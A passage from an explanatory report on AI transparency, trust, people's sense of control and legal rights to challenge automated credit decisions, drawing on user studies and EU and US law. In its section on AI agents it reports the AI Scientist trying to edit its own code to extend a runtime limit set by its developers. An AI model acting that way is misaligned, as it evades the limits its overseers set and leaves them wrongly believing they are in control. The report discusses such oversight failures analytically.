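Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that included them, or about 10%. Even this overstates how much checking they did, because Ding and colleagues counted it as a check if someone moved the mouse over a citation to see its web address, whether or not they opened the page.

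People gave lower trust ratings to answers they checked. They may have disliked what they found, or they may have checked answers they already doubted. When participants checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations. So random citations may stop raising trust once someone looks at them, but there were too few checks to be confident of this.

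ChatGPT wrote each answer first, and separate software then searched Google for web pages that matched it. Even the relevant citations could therefore help someone verify a statement but did not show where the model got it. In this respect they resemble post-hoc explanations. If the bank used such a tool to summarise applicants' files, a citation beside "unpaid debt" might point to a page the model had never used, and most officers would not find out.

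### Matching each claim to its evidence

More detailed provenance can make people more sceptical. *PaperTrail*, a tool for researchers who ask a language model about scientific papers, splits the model's answer into claims and searches the papers for evidence for each one. It marks unsupported claims and lists relevant claims the answer left out.

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) compared this system with an ordinary one that linked parts of the answer to passages in the papers. Twenty-six NASA scientists and engineers used both systems to improve drafts written by a language model. One draft compared four papers about exploring Mars, and the other defended one of the papers against criticism. The researchers suggested spending about 20 minutes on each draft.

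They measured reliance by how little of the draft people changed:

reliance = 1 − (words added, removed or replaced) / (words in the longer version)

The calculation leaves out common words such as "the". If a draft and its final version each have 200 remaining words and the participant replaces 50 of them, reliance is 0.75.

| | Ordinary source links | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
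| Reliance (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the final text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Ease of use | 5.05 | 4.48 |

PaperTrail lowered trust and was harder to use than ordinary links, but people changed about as much of the draft with either system. The small differences in reliance and confidence could be due to chance. With ordinary links, people who trusted the model more edited less (a correlation of 0.57), but with PaperTrail, trust and editing were almost unrelated (0.06).

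Time pressure is one likely reason. More than half of the participants mentioned it, and some also complained that the system was slow. One admitted relying on the AI more because time was short. Another did not believe everything the AI produced but thought it was close enough for the task. The loan officer with forty files to clear might react the same way to a list of unsupported claims.

The reliance score may also have missed some useful work. Someone who corrects a false figure in a draft may change only one word, and would get a much higher reliance score than someone who rewrites the whole draft in a different style but leaves the false figure in, despite having checked more carefully. Martin-Boyle and colleagues chose this measure to find out how much people edited, and they did not report whether the final texts were more accurate. It is therefore unclear whether PaperTrail helped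 people find mistakes, or whether the drafts were bad enough to justify the loss of trust.

### Photographs in the news

The largest experiment on provenance and trust concerns news, not decisions about people. Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026), in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, showed previews of news articles to 6,114 people in Norway, Britain and the United States. C2PA is a technical standard for recording a picture's origin and any later edits. The previews had no label, a logo, a short label with the source and date, or a full label that also described how the picture was verified and edited.

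More detail led to more trust in the news organisation. The logo raised trust by 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, the short label by 0.29 and the full label by 0.50. The effect was slightly larger for less trusted outlets.

However, the researchers could not find out how most of the pictures had been edited, so they used the same placeholder text in every description of edits. They also made up some other details that were not publicly available. Readers had no way of knowing this, and their trust increased anyway. None of the pictures were AI-generated, so the experiment can't show whether labels help people recognise fakes. Trattner and colleagues cite an earlier study in which labels helped people detect manipulated content but also made them trust some credible sources less.

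### Evidence or reassurance

A disclosure helps people judge a system only if a worse system would have produced a different one. Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust depends on the same idea. Probability theory gives it an exact form:

odds that the system is fair, after the disclosure = odds before × (chance of the disclosure if the system is fair / chance of it if the system is unfair)

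Suppose an auditor thinks a bank's system is equally likely to be fair or discriminatory. The bank then announces that a famous university developed it. If banks could say the same of 30% of fair systems and 30% of discriminatory ones, the ratio of these percentages is 1, so the auditor should still put the chance of fairness at 50%.

Now suppose the bank publishes its approval rates for equally creditworthy men and women, and the rates are equal. If 90% of fair systems would pass this test but only 20% of discriminatory ones would, the fraction is 90/20, or 4.5, and the chance that the system is fair rises to about 82%.

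By this standard, the university's name and the mere presence of a citation are mostly reassurance. So is an overall accuracy figure, unless the bank also publishes the accuracy it would get by approving everyone. A diverse data set is weak evidence, because a confounded data set can be just as diverse. Results for each group and a count of the records the vendor deleted from each group are much stronger evidence. A sample of labelled data is useful when people can check the labels themselves.

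Stronger evidence can also lose its value if the bank chooses what to publish. A discriminatory bank could compare approval rates by sex, race, age and postcode, and publish only a comparison that showed no gap. If at least one such comparison existed for 80% of discriminatory systems, the fraction would fall from 4.5 to about 1.1, and the auditor should put the chance that the system is fair at only 53%. The auditor would learn much more by choosing the comparison and asking the bank for the result.

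## Do transparency and explanations give people a sense of control?

Explanations alone seem to do little for people's sense of control. Being able to change a system's output matters more, even when people can change it only slightly. Few experiments have directly tested whether an explanation makes people feel more in control. Much of the evidence is instead about how willing people are to use a system they can see into or adjust.

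### Measuring the feeling of control

Psychologists usually call the sense of control the sense of agency. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) describes two levels of it. The feeling of agency is the background experience of "I did that" when someone presses a switch and the light comes on. The judgement of agency comes afterwards, when the person thinks about what caused the result.

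Researchers measure the judgement by asking people about it, either with a single question or with a questionnaire, such as the six-item one in *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a study of household robots. The answers can be misleading because people may say what they think the researcher wants to hear, a weakness noted in *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis*. People's general opinion of a device can also affect their ratings. In *Sense of Agency and User Experience*, Bergström, Knibbe and colleagues (2022) compared touchpads, buttons and taps on a person's own skin, and concluded that other parts of the experience affected how much control people reported. A loan officer who likes her new screen might report more control over lending without having gained any.

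Researchers usually measure the sense of control, or agency, through intentional binding, without asking people about it. People tend to judge an action and its result as closer together in time when they feel they caused the result. If a tone sounds 500 milliseconds after someone presses a key and they estimate the gap at 450, their error is −50 milliseconds. Researchers compare these errors between conditions and take shorter estimates as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

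In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) used both measures with 13 people who supervised a simulated flight and had to avoid other aircraft. At the lowest level of automation, participants chose a new heading, dialled it in and pressed a button to carry it out. At higher levels, the computer took over the choice of heading, then the dialling, and finally the button. With each step, participants said they had less of a role in causing the manoeuvre, and they judged that its result took longer to appear.

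At the second-highest level of automation, the computer chose the heading but nothing happened until the participant pressed the button. People felt less control than when they had chosen the heading themselves. A loan officer whose only task is to click "confirm" is in much the same position. The experiment varied what people did, not what they knew, so it can't show whether explaining the computer's choice would have restored their sense of control.

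Researchers disagree about whether binding measures agency at all. In a 2019 virtual reality experiment, Suzuki and colleagues found just as much binding when people did nothing as when they acted, which suggests that people may perceive any cause and its effect as close together. FORRT's online replication entry, *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, lists one attempt to repeat this result, and it failed. That attempt, Wiesing and Zimmermann's *Intentional binding* (2024), found more binding when people acted. But *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding* (2024) argues that earlier experiments did not separate intention from other possible causes of binding.

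According to *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, binding tracked the sense of agency when two people worked together but not when a person worked with a computer. Binding also concerns delays of a few seconds at most, so it would be of little use for a loan decision that takes three days. Neither measure shows how much control a person has.

### Being able to change the answer

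An explanation can show the loan officer why an applicant scored 52, but it doesn't let her change the score. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) ran the best-known experiments on letting people change an algorithm's answer, reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. They asked participants to predict real high-school students' percentile ranks, from 1 to 100, on a maths test. Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy, and could use a statistical model they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average.

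The first experiment had 288 participants. Only 32% of those who could not change the model's forecasts chose to use it, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% of those who could overrule half of the forecasts.

The second experiment, with 816 people, tested how much freedom they needed.

| Largest adjustment allowed | Chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
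|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | None |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

The differences between the three adjustable versions could be due to chance. An adjustment of two percentiles does little to correct a forecast that is off by 17.5, so the expectation of fixing the model's mistakes probably wasn't why people chose it. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control but were not very sensitive to how much they had.

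In the third experiment, participants had to use one of the forecasting methods and then rated it. Those who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles were about as satisfied as those who could change them freely, and both groups were more satisfied than those who could not change them. When participants later chose their own method, those offered limited adjustments forecast more accurately than those offered unlimited ones, because they stayed closer to the model.

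The effect also occurs with human forecasts. In a further experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues found that letting people make small adjustments raised the share who would use another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, about as large an increase as for the model. They measured choices and satisfaction but did not ask people how much control they felt they had.

Participants in those experiments knew nothing about how the model worked, so explaining it might have had the same effect as letting them adjust its predictions. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, tested this with 280 people who predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, the time and the type of day. Half the groups saw graphs of how an interpretable additive model used each of these inputs. Separately, some participants could change the model's predictions freely,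 others by up to 50 bicycles, and others not at all.

People were again more willing to use the model when they could adjust its predictions. Seeing the graphs made only a small difference, which could be due to chance. The two effects seemed largely independent, so there was no sign that understanding the model made people care less about being able to adjust its predictions.

This is the most direct comparison of knowing why with being able to change the result, but it can't rule out a modest benefit from the graphs. People who could change predictions freely never had to choose whether to use the model, so the graphs' effect on that choice could be tested on only 180 participants. Those 180 chose once, before making any predictions, so the graphs could reassure them about the model in general but could not help them with a particular case, which is the help a loan officer usually wants.

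### Control over how a system works

People can also influence a system before it produces an answer. Cheng and Chouldechova's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2023) calls this process control and compares it with outcome control, the ability to change or appeal against a prediction. In their online experiments, people were more willing to use a model if they had chosen which algorithm developers would train. Choosing the model's inputs had no such effect, and having both process and outcome control worked no better than having one. The experiments only partly reproduced Dietvorst and colleagues' earlier findings on adjusting predictions, so the large effects in that earlier work may not appear everywhere.

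It is odd that choosing the inputs didn't help, because most people have views on which facts should count in a decision and few have views on algorithms. Perhaps participants couldn't tell what difference their choice would make. If so, an explanation might help people use the control they have.

Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (*EXMOS*, 2024) studied this with health experts who tried to improve a model that predicted diabetes by correcting its training data. The experts could do this by hand, for example by removing a type of blood pressure reading if they thought it was irrelevant, or excluding patients over 80 if they thought those patients didn't belong in the data. They could also let the software list possible problems, such as extreme values or duplicates, and tick the ones it should correct. The software then retrained the model and updated the explanations.

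The researchers compared three sets of explanations, in one study with 70 experts and another with 30.

| Version | What the experts saw |
|---|---|
| Data-centred | The range and spread of each measurement, the main biases and extreme values, and a score for data quality |
| Model-centred | The factors that mattered most to the model, and simple rules that approximated its predictions |
| Combined | All of the above |

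Experts who used the combined version improved the model most. They also found the work more demanding, but this did not reduce their trust in the system or their understanding of it. The model-centred version gave too little guidance on what to correct, presumably because a list of important factors doesn't show which records are wrong. The data-centred version particularly helped experts understand what had changed after a correction.

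Bhattacharya and colleagues measured trust, understanding and improvements to the model, so their results are more about actual control than the feeling of it. The results suggest that people need information about the part of the system they can change. Actual control can also do harm. If an expert removes everyone over 80 from the training data, the model can't learn about such patients. The bank's vendor caused the same problem when it deleted borrowers with short credit histories.

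Wu, Liu and colleagues tried putting explanations and controls side by side in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2026). They distinguish an imbalance of information, when people can't see how a system chooses what to show them, from an imbalance of power, when they can't influence the choice. A "why you see this" label addresses only the first. It may show someone that a video appeared because of their age without letting them reduce how much age counts.

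Their prototype looked like the video app TikTok. Users could set how much their age and location, searches, viewing habits, stated interests and friends should affect what they saw. A coloured icon on each video showed which kind of data had mattered most. Someone who raised the setting for viewing habits could check that the change had worked by seeing whether more green icons appeared. A diary also recorded how users' actions had altered their recommendations.

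In interviews, 19 people said that such features helped them understand how their own behaviour shaped the results, and they wanted to actively influence those results. But the prototype was only a clickable mock-up of an app, so the interviews show that people liked the idea of this control. They don't show whether the controls would work in a real recommender or whether people would keep using them after the first week.

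### Can more information reduce autonomy?

Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, argue that explanations can weaken a person's sense of control. Someone who reads that the AI considered factors they had overlooked may start to question their own judgement. This takes mental effort, and when it exceeds their mental capacity, they feel less in control and eventually stop engaging with the decision.

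The evidence cited for overload is research in which physicians performed at 55% with explanations of a whole model and at 81% to 87% with explanations of single outputs, which took much less effort. This research compares two kinds of explanation and measures performance instead of autonomy.

Margondai and Mouloua turned their argument into a mathematical model. Autonomy, by which they mean the feeling of control, starts at 1 and rises or falls over time, with random ups and downs. Its average rate of growth depends on the amount of information, *I*, on a scale from 0 to 5:

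growth rate = 0.10 − 0.05*I* − 0.01*I*²

When *I* is 1, the rate is 0.04 and autonomy grows. When *I* is 4, the rate is −0.26 and autonomy shrinks. The rate is zero when *I* is about 1.53, so any more information than that gradually reduces autonomy. A person gives up when autonomy falls to a minimum, which is lower for people with a larger working memory. The model predicts that someone with an average working memory will give up after about 25 minutes when *I* is 4.

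The researchers then simulated three policies over 100 minutes.

| Policy | Final autonomy | Users who gave up | Decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 1.97 | 10% | 4.1 |
| As much information as possible | 0.50 | 96% | 6.4 |
| More or less, depending on the user's state | 0.99 | 47% | 7.8 |

The best policy gives people information while their autonomy is high and stops when it gets low. Even so, nearly half of the simulated users gave up. Giving people as much information as possible still led to better decisions than giving them none.

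These results depend heavily on the assumptions. Both terms containing *I* are negative, so in this model any information reduces people's sense of control, and telling them nothing best protects their autonomy. Margondai and Mouloua assumed this harm when they wrote the equation, so the equation can't be evidence for it. The simulated users follow the same equation, so their behaviour shows that the calculations are consistent but provides no evidence about real people.

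Some of the calculations aren't consistent either. The paper's formula gives an average autonomy of about 2.7 after 100 minutes with no information, but one of its tables gives 1.27. The threshold of 1.53 is also hard to apply, because the paper suggests several ways to measure information, including the number of factors on the screen and a five-point scale of detail. In January 2026 Margondai and Mouloua wrote that they were testing four of the model's predictions on people, but they had no results yet. Until they report some, the threshold is best read as an illustration.

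### The objection to withholding information

If a bank followed this model, its software might leave out the third reason for refusing an applicant because it inferred that she was too tired to read it. That would be paternalistic, because the bank would be withholding information from an adult for her own good without asking her. Margondai and Mouloua ask whether it would be fair to give people with a smaller working memory less information relevant to their decisions, and they worry that software that infers people's mental states could manipulate them.

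The objection is stronger than they allow, because they use "autonomy" to mean a feeling. Without the relevant facts, the applicant can't decide based on her own reasons and values. If she never learns that a stranger's debt is on her file, she may feel calmer and more in control, yet decide to pay off the wrong card. The bank also has a reason to prefer short explanations, since applicants who know less will find fewer grounds for complaint.

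Overload is still a problem, but a bank can deal with it by putting the main reason first and the rest a click away. *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (Jang and Sundar, 2026) suggests going further and letting people choose which explanations they see and when.

Letting people choose whether to read an explanation suits applicants better than loan officers. An applicant who doesn't want to read the details mostly affects herself, but when participants in Chan's lending experiment avoided the AI's reasons, any harm would have fallen on borrowers. Requiring a loan officer to read the reasons for a refusal isn't paternalistic, because the requirement is meant to protect the applicant.

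### Feeling in charge without being in charge

People can be wrong in either direction about whether they are in control, as *Rethinking personhood and agency* points out. Didion and colleagues mention gamblers who bet more when they place the bet themselves, although the odds are the same. The experiments on adjustable forecasts suggest that a designer could produce the same illusion with little effort.

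Suppose the bank lets its loan officer move any applicant's score up or down by up to two points. With the cut-off at 60, she can change the recommendation only for applicants who score 58, 59, 60 or 61. If five applicants in 100 score in that range and the bank must follow the adjusted score, she can't affect the decisions on the other 95. Yet she might be almost as content as an officer who could change scores by any amount, and just as willing to use the system.

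Some kinds of control don't affect the decision. Jang and Sundar cite an experiment in which people felt more in control when they could set the tone and length of an AI's answers. In Chen and Sundar's work on biased training data, merely inviting people to give feedback increased their feeling of agency.

Giving people limited control isn't always a trick. In the forecasting experiments, the limits made people more accurate because the model was better at the task than they were. An employer could have good reason to impose such limits, provided it tells staff how little they can change and doesn't blame them for outcomes they couldn't change.

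Someone who follows a system nearly all the time may still have real control. The loan officer who followed 95 of 100 recommendations could have overruled any of them, so she could truthfully say that she had the final word, although her few overrides made the decisions slightly worse.

A bank could test whether an officer's sense of control is justified by secretly adding applications on which the system's recommendation is plainly wrong. If the officer accepts those recommendations as readily as the others and still reports a high level of control, the feeling doesn't reflect any influence that would protect an applicant.

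### AI agents that act for people

An AI agent takes a general instruction, works out the steps and carries them out, for example by browsing websites, running code or editing files. The user makes fewer of the decisions, so they have less to feel in control of.

Didion and colleagues tested a very simple version of this. People pressed a key, a computer voice said "left" or "right", and a character in a game then moved that way and won or lost points. In some rounds people chose the direction with an arrow key, and in others they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random.

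Whether or not people had chosen the direction, they showed binding between their key press and the computer's voice, but not between the voice and the character's movement. But when the researchers asked whether they had caused the movement, people who had chosen the direction mostly said yes, while those who had pressed the space bar mostly said no.

Didion and colleagues conclude that people who give instructions to a computer may not feel responsible for the result unless something prompts them to think about it. Their evidence that the feeling is missing is limited, because they first adjusted each estimate for the length of the delay. This adjustment tends to centre the errors on zero, so the results show more clearly that binding was weaker for the movement than that it was absent. A voice that says "left" is also very different from an agent that spends an hour on a loan file.

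When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", because the agent would ask permission before important actions and they could interrupt it at any time. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data Society, reply that a pause button doesn't help people who can't tell what the agent has done or when to press it. From fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, they conclude that people overseeing an agent need to know its limits, see what it is doing, have meaningful control over it and have enough time to step in. Transparency can meet the first two of these needs.

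One of their examples is the AI Scientist, a research automation system that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024. During testing, its developers limited how long an experiment could run. When experiments took too long, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit. Anyone who had set that limit without looking at the code would have wrongly felt in control.

Passi and Singh also warn that nominal control can leave users to take the blame for failures they had no practical way to prevent. They want the companies that build and deploy agents to share responsibility for oversight and to give overseers enough time, training and authority.

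The explanation an agent should give depends partly on when the user can still act. Jang and Sundar propose three kinds of explanation. The table uses the example of a loan officer who has asked a team of agents to gather an applicant's records and draft a recommendation.

| Explanation | What the officer would see | When it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Action and process | Which records the agents plan to request, and how they have interpreted her instruction | Especially before they start, while she can correct the plan |
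| Uncertainty | That an agent matched a debt to the applicant by name alone | During the work or afterwards |
| Coordination | Whether two agents that agree used separate sources or the same credit file | Ideally before they start, so that she can change their roles |

The last row deals with agreement between two agents, which is easily mistaken for independent confirmation. If both relied on the same false entry, their agreement adds no evidence for their conclusion.

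Jang and Sundar criticise ChatGPT's agent mode for listing more steps than anyone would want to review. They also complain that users could only pause the agent or take over the browser, and could not give it new instructions while it worked. Their position paper doesn't test these views on users. Still, timing matters for control, because a detailed log that arrives after the agent has sent a refusal letter may help the officer investigate a mistake but comes too late for her to prevent it.

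### Hidden instructions

Chatbots and agents built on language models also follow instructions that their users usually can't see. These standing instructions, called a system prompt, come from the developer or the company offering the service and take priority over what the user types. A bank could instruct its chatbot to be polite, to protect personal data, and never to suggest that a refusal might be mistaken.

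Companies can change these instructions overnight. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes how xAI changed the prompt of its chatbot Grok several times in one week of July 2025, adding and removing rules on political correctness. Most companies keep their prompts confidential, partly to protect their methods and to stop people from getting round safety rules, though some have begun to publish them.

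Neumann and colleagues analysed what real system prompts cover, then surveyed 109 users. An overwhelming majority wanted transparency about the prompts. They cared particularly about privacy and freedom from bias. They also wanted meaningful control, but what they considered meaningful depended on which part of the system's behaviour an instruction governed.

The survey recorded what people said they wanted, but perhaps few of them would read a published prompt, just as few people checked ChatGPT's citations. Journalists and researchers could still examine the prompt on behalf of users who don't read it.

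Publishing a prompt would let users know about a rule without giving them any power over it. Many services let people write their own instructions or choose a personality for the chatbot, but Neumann and colleagues explain that these rank below the company's instructions. An applicant could therefore give the bank's chatbot a warmer tone, but it would still never suggest that her application might have been refused by mistake.

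## What can a person affected by a decision find out and challenge?

In the European Union, people can demand a copy of the data a lender holds about them. If software alone refused them a loan, they can also get an explanation and can usually have a human review the decision. Newer rules cover decisions that people make with an AI's help, and mostly take effect in December 2027. These rights are little help to someone who doesn't notice that a decision is wrong. In a large British experiment, explaining how an algorithm worked made people less likely to notice that its rule was bad.

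### Was the decision automated?

Suppose the bank in the loan example operates in the EU and refuses the applicant who scored 52. The debt that lowered her score by 20 points belongs to a stranger. Her rights depend partly on whether the software or the loan officer refused her.

The main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data. The Court of Justice of the EU's credit scoring ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), sets out the relevant articles. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. It allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the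 person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

An organisation that makes decisions this way must tell people that it does so, without waiting for them to ask, and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. People can request the same information later, along with a copy of their data.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. At this bank, a loan officer sees each recommendation and makes the decision, so Article 22 doesn't apply if she considers the case properly. But it can apply even when a person signs off. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA treated a credit score as an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on it. An officer who follows 88 of 100 recommendations may well be drawing strongly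 on them. That case involved an outside agency's score, though, and a court might reason differently about a bank's own software.

Oddly, an applicant has more rights if the officer barely glances at her file than if the officer reads it carefully and makes a mistake, and she can't easily find out which happened. In both cases, she can get a copy of her data and have errors corrected, so she can have the stranger's debt removed.

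### A refused phone contract

The *Dun & Bradstreet* case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring company, had concluded from an automated assessment that she couldn't be relied on to pay. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that indicated very good credit, despite the refusal.

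An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had broken the GDPR. The company still gave CK no more information, and the city council of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the judgment, decided that the company had already told her enough. CK went to another court, which appointed an expert. The expert thought CK needed her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that CK could check this information, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same rule over a year.

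The Court of Justice of the EU, by contrast, held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used. A complex formula or a description of every step doesn't meet this standard, because most people could not follow either. The complexity of a system doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the result it gave CK differed from the one that led to the refusal.

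The words "actually applied" in effect make faithfulness a legal requirement. The fairwashed rule described earlier, which matched a bank's model in 90% of cases but hid the model's discrimination, would presumably not meet that requirement.

The Court suggested that a counterfactual might be enough for a credit profile, meaning that the company would tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is easier to read than a formula, but it lets the bank choose which change to mention. Without the false debt, the applicant who scored 52 would have scored 72. If a higher income would have added eight points, the bank could truthfully write that a higher income would have got her the loan, without mentioning the debt. She therefore also needs the copy of her data, which the Court treats as a separate right.

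### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring and hiring tools, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy. A system stays in this category even if a human makes the decision, because under the European Commission's draft guidelines only the system's intended purpose matters (Kowalski, 2026, *AI Act*).

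Developers of high-risk systems will have to examine their training data for bias and record its origin. They will have to give deployers, the organisations that use a system, enough information to interpret its output, and design the system so that people can oversee and override it. The overseers must be made aware of automation bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

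| Duty | Who has it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a solely automated decision and allow a challenge (GDPR) | Lender or scoring company | In force |
| Tell people that they are talking to an AI | Developer | In force since August 2026 |
| Data governance, information for deployers, design for human oversight | Developer | Postponed to December 2027 |
| Tell people that a high-risk system helped to decide about them | Lender | Postponed to December 2027 |
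| Explain an individual decision based on a high-risk system | Lender | In force on paper |
| Publish a summary of a general-purpose model's training content | Developer | In force since August 2025 |

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* would close a gap in the GDPR, whose rules on automated decisions cover only those based "solely" on automated processing. It entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects someone in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A guide for deployers, *EU AI Act Article 86*, points out that this includes decisions in which a human takes part. If a lender uses such a system, for example, the lender has to give the applicant the explanation, using information from the developer.

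The July regulation did not postpone Article 86, so the article formally took effect in August 2026. But under the regulation, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly from then on. Read literally, this rule gives the applicant no right to an explanation under the AI Act yet, and a bank could avoid the duty to explain for years by not making such changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

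The summaries of training content concern general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers of these models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, according to the Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog. A summary might help an author find out whether a developer used certain kinds of books, but it can't help an applicant find a false debt in her file.

The GDPR may also change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that national governments had agreed on a position on simplifying it. At the time, The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reported that the European Parliament had not adopted its own position, so the reform was still far from becoming law. An early proposal would have weakened Article 22, but *The Digital Omnibus*, by the network of digital rights groups EDRi, found that the proposal no longer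 appeared in a draft discussed by governments.

### Refusal letters in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to the specific reasons, in an adverse-action notice. This right applies whether a person, software or both made the decision, so applicants don't have to show that software decided alone.

Lenders that use complicated AI models must still give specific reasons when they refuse an applicant. PYMNTS, a payments news site, reports on guidance about this from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator. The bureau noted that models may draw on data from consumer surveillance, so applicants can be refused for reasons that seem unrelated to their finances. Lenders therefore can't tick the closest reason on a sample form if it doesn't reflect why they refused someone. The bureau can withdraw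 this guidance, but the duty to give specific reasons would remain because it comes from the Act.

If the lender relied on a credit report, another federal law requires the notice to name the bureau that supplied it and lets the applicant dispute errors with that bureau. The bureau's name may be the most useful part of the notice for someone whose file wrongly includes a stranger's debt. These laws don't give applicants a general right to have a human reconsider the loan decision, whereas the GDPR does for many automated decisions.

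### Can people spot a wrong decision?

The FCA experiment by Belton and colleagues tested whether explanations help people recognise decisions they should challenge. The 8,860 participants imagined they were applying for credit. For each of five applications, they saw the applicant's profile, the decision and an explanation, and then accepted or challenged the decision. The researchers warned them that the algorithm could make mistakes and paid them for correct answers.

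Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation:

- **Data:** everything available to the algorithm, including facts it ignored, with the source of each fact and the average for past applicants.
- **Factors:** only the facts the algorithm used, how important each was, and whether it made approval more or less likely.
- **Combined:** the facts the algorithm used, with their importance, sources and averages.
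- **Combined with rule:** the same information plus the exact rule that produced the decision.

Two of the five decisions were right, and the other three were refusals with planted errors. Two of these refusals came up earlier: the one with the false collection account, and the one in which the algorithm judged an applicant earning £180,000 on a collection account alone. In the third, the algorithm did not consider important facts, including an income of £280,000. The table shows how many people challenged each mistaken refusal.

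| Error | Data | Factors | Combined | Combined with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False collection account | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Relied on one fact | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Ignored relevant facts | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |

Almost everyone caught the false account. The bad rules were harder to spot, and people did worst when they could read the exact rule. Participants caught an average of 2.2 of the three errors with the data explanation and 1.8 with the rule.

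All four groups accepted the correct refusal about equally often, at around 94%, so the people who saw only data were not simply more suspicious. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see a rule check whether the algorithm followed it and forget to ask whether the rule makes sense. Someone who reads that a collection account leads to refusal, and sees a collection account in the profile, may conclude that the refusal is justified.

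Participants didn't notice that they were doing worse. Of those who saw the data explanation, 72% felt confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, compared with 76% to 78% in the other groups, and 62% thought they had enough information, compared with 74% to 78%.

In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the court rejected complex formulas as explanations because people can't understand them. The rule in this experiment was short enough to read but still made people's judgement worse, which suggests that readability isn't the only problem. A refused applicant may do better to look through all her data before reading the bank's reasons, though the experiment didn't test that order.

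Every group received some explanation, so the results can't show whether explanations are better than none. The study also used a simplified model of who misses payments to determine which refusals were wrong, and a real lender might have other grounds for refusing someone. Real applicants probably catch fewer false records than these participants did. They may not remember every account they have held, they aren't paid to look for errors, and making a challenge takes more work than clicking a button.

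Britain has no specific rule that lenders must explain their AI systems, according to Belton and colleagues. But the FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to give customers information that helps them make good decisions, and to test that information where appropriate. Firms would learn much more from a test like this one, with planted errors, than from a satisfaction survey.

### What refused applicants want to know

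Counterfactuals seem ideal for someone who has just been refused, because they show what would have led to approval. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people want them. In the larger of its two studies, 960 Americans read about someone who had applied for a laptop loan or a mortgage. They repeatedly chose whether that person would prefer a counterfactual or a ranking of the factors behind the decision.

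After an approval, people clearly preferred the ranking, presumably because few successful applicants care how they might have failed. After a refusal, counterfactuals were about as popular as rankings. The smaller study, with 216 people, also found no clear favourite for refused loans, so a bank could reasonably send both to refused applicants.

People also generally preferred explanations with six factors to those with three, and specific facts to broad categories. For small loans that were refused, however, the preference for six factors could have been due to chance. All the participants were choosing for an imaginary person, and Ramon and colleagues did not test whether the preferred explanations helped anyone challenge a decision or apply successfully the next time.

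An explanation can also affect whether a decision seems fair, though evidence on how much is mixed. Belton and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Binns and colleagues in which the kind of explanation mattered less to people's sense of justice than the situation in which an organisation used the algorithm. They also cite a small experiment by Dodge and colleagues, with 160 participants, in which the kind of explanation influenced judgements of fairness.

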